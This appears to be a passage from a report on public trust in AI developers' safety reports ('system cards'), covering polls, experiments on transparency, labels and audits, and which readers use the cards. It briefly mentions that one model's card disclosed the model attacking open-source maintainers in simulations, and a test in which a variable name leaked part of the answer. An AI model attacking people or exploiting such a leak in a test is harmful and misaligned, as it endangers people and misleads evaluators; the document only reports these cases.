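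In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56% in two years. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. The researchers think greater experience with AI probably made people more aware of its limits. If so, trust fell partly because people judged AI more accurately, but the survey can't establish the cause. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

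People who see AI companies' policy proposals as self-serving may well see their safety test results the same way. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults, 43% thought the AI industry had designed its proposals for regulation mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The poll question was only about the proposals, not test results.

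O'Neill doubted that polls measure trust at all. She noticed that people who say they distrust an industry keep buying its products, even when they have alternatives. American behaviour towards AI partly fits this pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed. But some people do act on their distrust. Among the half of adults who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew Research Center that a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information.

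Using a product is also a poor measure of trust in its safety. Someone can rely on a chatbot to draft emails and still think its maker is reckless about biological weapons. Nor can people opt out of the risk by avoiding AI, since an AI-assisted attack can still cut them off from a hospital or a bank account. O'Neill accepts that actions reveal little about trust when people can't opt out, and she thinks what people say is weak evidence too. Polls and sales figures are therefore both poor measures of public trust when it comes to the catastrophic risks that come first in a system card.

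### Experiments on trust

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring or independent checks. They were predicting their own reactions, and most people would find it odd to say that a safety check made them less trusting. KPMG also sells assurance services. Experiments give better evidence because researchers can vary what people learn about a company and compare their responses.

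In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had 600 people in Singapore rate short descriptions of invented companies. Each description covered five topics: how much the company explained its technology, whether it considered society and listened to feedback, which standards it followed, what data it used, and how many kinds of situation its technology could handle. Each topic had three possible values, giving 243 combinations. Participants rated 40 companies each, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice, which left 16,200 ratings to analyse.

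| What the description said | Compared with | Increase in rating |
|---|---|---|
| The company fully explains how its AI works | It explains nothing | 1.82 |
| It explains selectively | It explains nothing | 0.87 |
| It considers the benefits to society and uses customer feedback | It does neither | 1.52 |
| It follows international standards | It follows its own | 0.62 |
| Its AI handles many complex situations | It handles only standard ones | 0.14 |

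These increases are large relative to the starting rating of about 2.9, the estimate for a company with the least favourable description on every subject. A promise of full explanation raised the rating 13 times as much as better performance did.

However, no participant read an explanation. Prissé and colleagues conclude that publicly explaining a technology inspires confidence whether or not people understand the explanation. That is encouraging for companies that want trust, but a careless developer could apparently gain undeserved trust by publishing a long, uninformative report.

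The effect is probably smaller in real life. Participants knew only five things about each company, and had no news stories, personal experience or competing claims to weigh against them. The researchers also recruited through Telegram groups. Participants were 32 years old on average, and two-thirds had a university-level education.

Labels and audits seem to work in a similar way. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively if a genuine and credible audit backs them. In later experiments, even a simple label raised trust, and people who had seen a labelled system became less trusting of unlabelled ones. A survey experiment with 3,002 people found that companies gained from having their AI audited, but that people valued self-audits less than external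 ones. People evidently pay some attention to who does the checking, which counts against system cards that consist mostly of a developer's own tests.

Research on elections suggests that disclosing bad news may do little damage to trust. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues showed 2,000 Americans descriptions of post-election audits. How officials conducted the audit affected voters' confidence much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI companies the same way, a developer could report ordinary failures without losing much trust, provided its methods looked sound. However, a break-in at another company might count as an exceptionally large error, and people may be more willing to forgive a counting mistake than a hacking incident.

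Earlier work gives reason to expect less from disclosure. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen et al., 2013) reports similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had small and sometimes negative effects on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. The benefit disappeared when the explanation came with too much detail. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust. If readers of safety reports behave similarly, disclosure will matter most after something has gone wrong,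 and a clear account will build more trust than an exhaustive one.

The accuracy of an explanation also affects trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with nine combinations of model accuracy and explanation fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The model's accuracy had the largest effect on trust. For a moderately accurate model, unfaithful explanations lowered trust, while faithful ones did not. The trust participants showed through their actions also differed from the trust they reported, which supports O'Neill's doubts about polls.

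These experiments used invented companies, labels, election audits or explanations of individual decisions rather than system cards, so they can only suggest how people might respond to a 212-page report.

Researchers could test the cards themselves by adapting the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Each participant in that study saw eight answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong, with one of five kinds of explanation. The equal split lets researchers check whether an explanation makes people trust the wrong answers as well.

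A study of system cards could give participants reports on models that the researchers know to be well or badly tested, and show some participants only a summary or an outside review. A useful card would raise trust in a well-tested model and lower it in a badly tested one, while a card that raised trust equally in both would only be persuasive. The researchers could also plant a fault, like the variable name that revealed part of the answer in OpenAI's protein test, and check who noticed it.

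### Who reads the reports?

Most of the documented readers study AI companies or write about them. They include Simula's team, the Midas Project and journalists looking for news that a launch announcement omits. These readers are few, but they can reach many others, so the number of people who open a card is a poor measure of its influence.

The general public has less reason to read these reports. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so Anthropic's very long reports describe products that most Americans did not use. The public is mainly interested in having someone competent check the reports. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, found very strong support for monitoring and overseeing the most powerful AI systems.

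Security researchers can use a card to learn what kind of attack to prepare for. Open-source maintainers, for example, could learn from GPT-6 Astra's card that the model had attacked people like them in simulations, which was not in the launch announcement. A card is less useful for fixing a particular product, because developers rightly withhold the details of unpatched flaws.

Business customers have practical uses for the reports. A company building its own chatbot could learn from Anthropic's results that the model handles harmful requests much better with good standing instructions, and then write such instructions. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Blueprints of Trust* that a card should help a buyer judge whether a system suits the intended task, how often it is likely to fail, and where a person should check its work. They work at the software company Red Hat, and their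 paper proposes better cards but doesn't measure how many buyers consult the existing ones.

Their account also suggests that frontier developers leave out some of what buyers need. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect procurement, legal and governance staff to rely on records of where training data came from and whether the developer had the right to use it. Anthropic's September card has little on either. Buyers also struggle to compare products because each developer arranges its reports differently. The paper recommends machine-readable formats so that a company could automatically check a new model against its own requirements.

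Regulators have a formal reason to read the reports, but they often need more information than the reports contain, as the EU's confidential model reports and California's subpoenas to OpenAI show. A published report helps investigators decide which internal records to request.

Brundage and colleagues point out that investors and insurers also need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist and work, because a serious failure could cost them a lot of money. A card may not give them the latest information. An investor who read only the November card for Mythos 5.2 would have missed what Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing the next day about its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.
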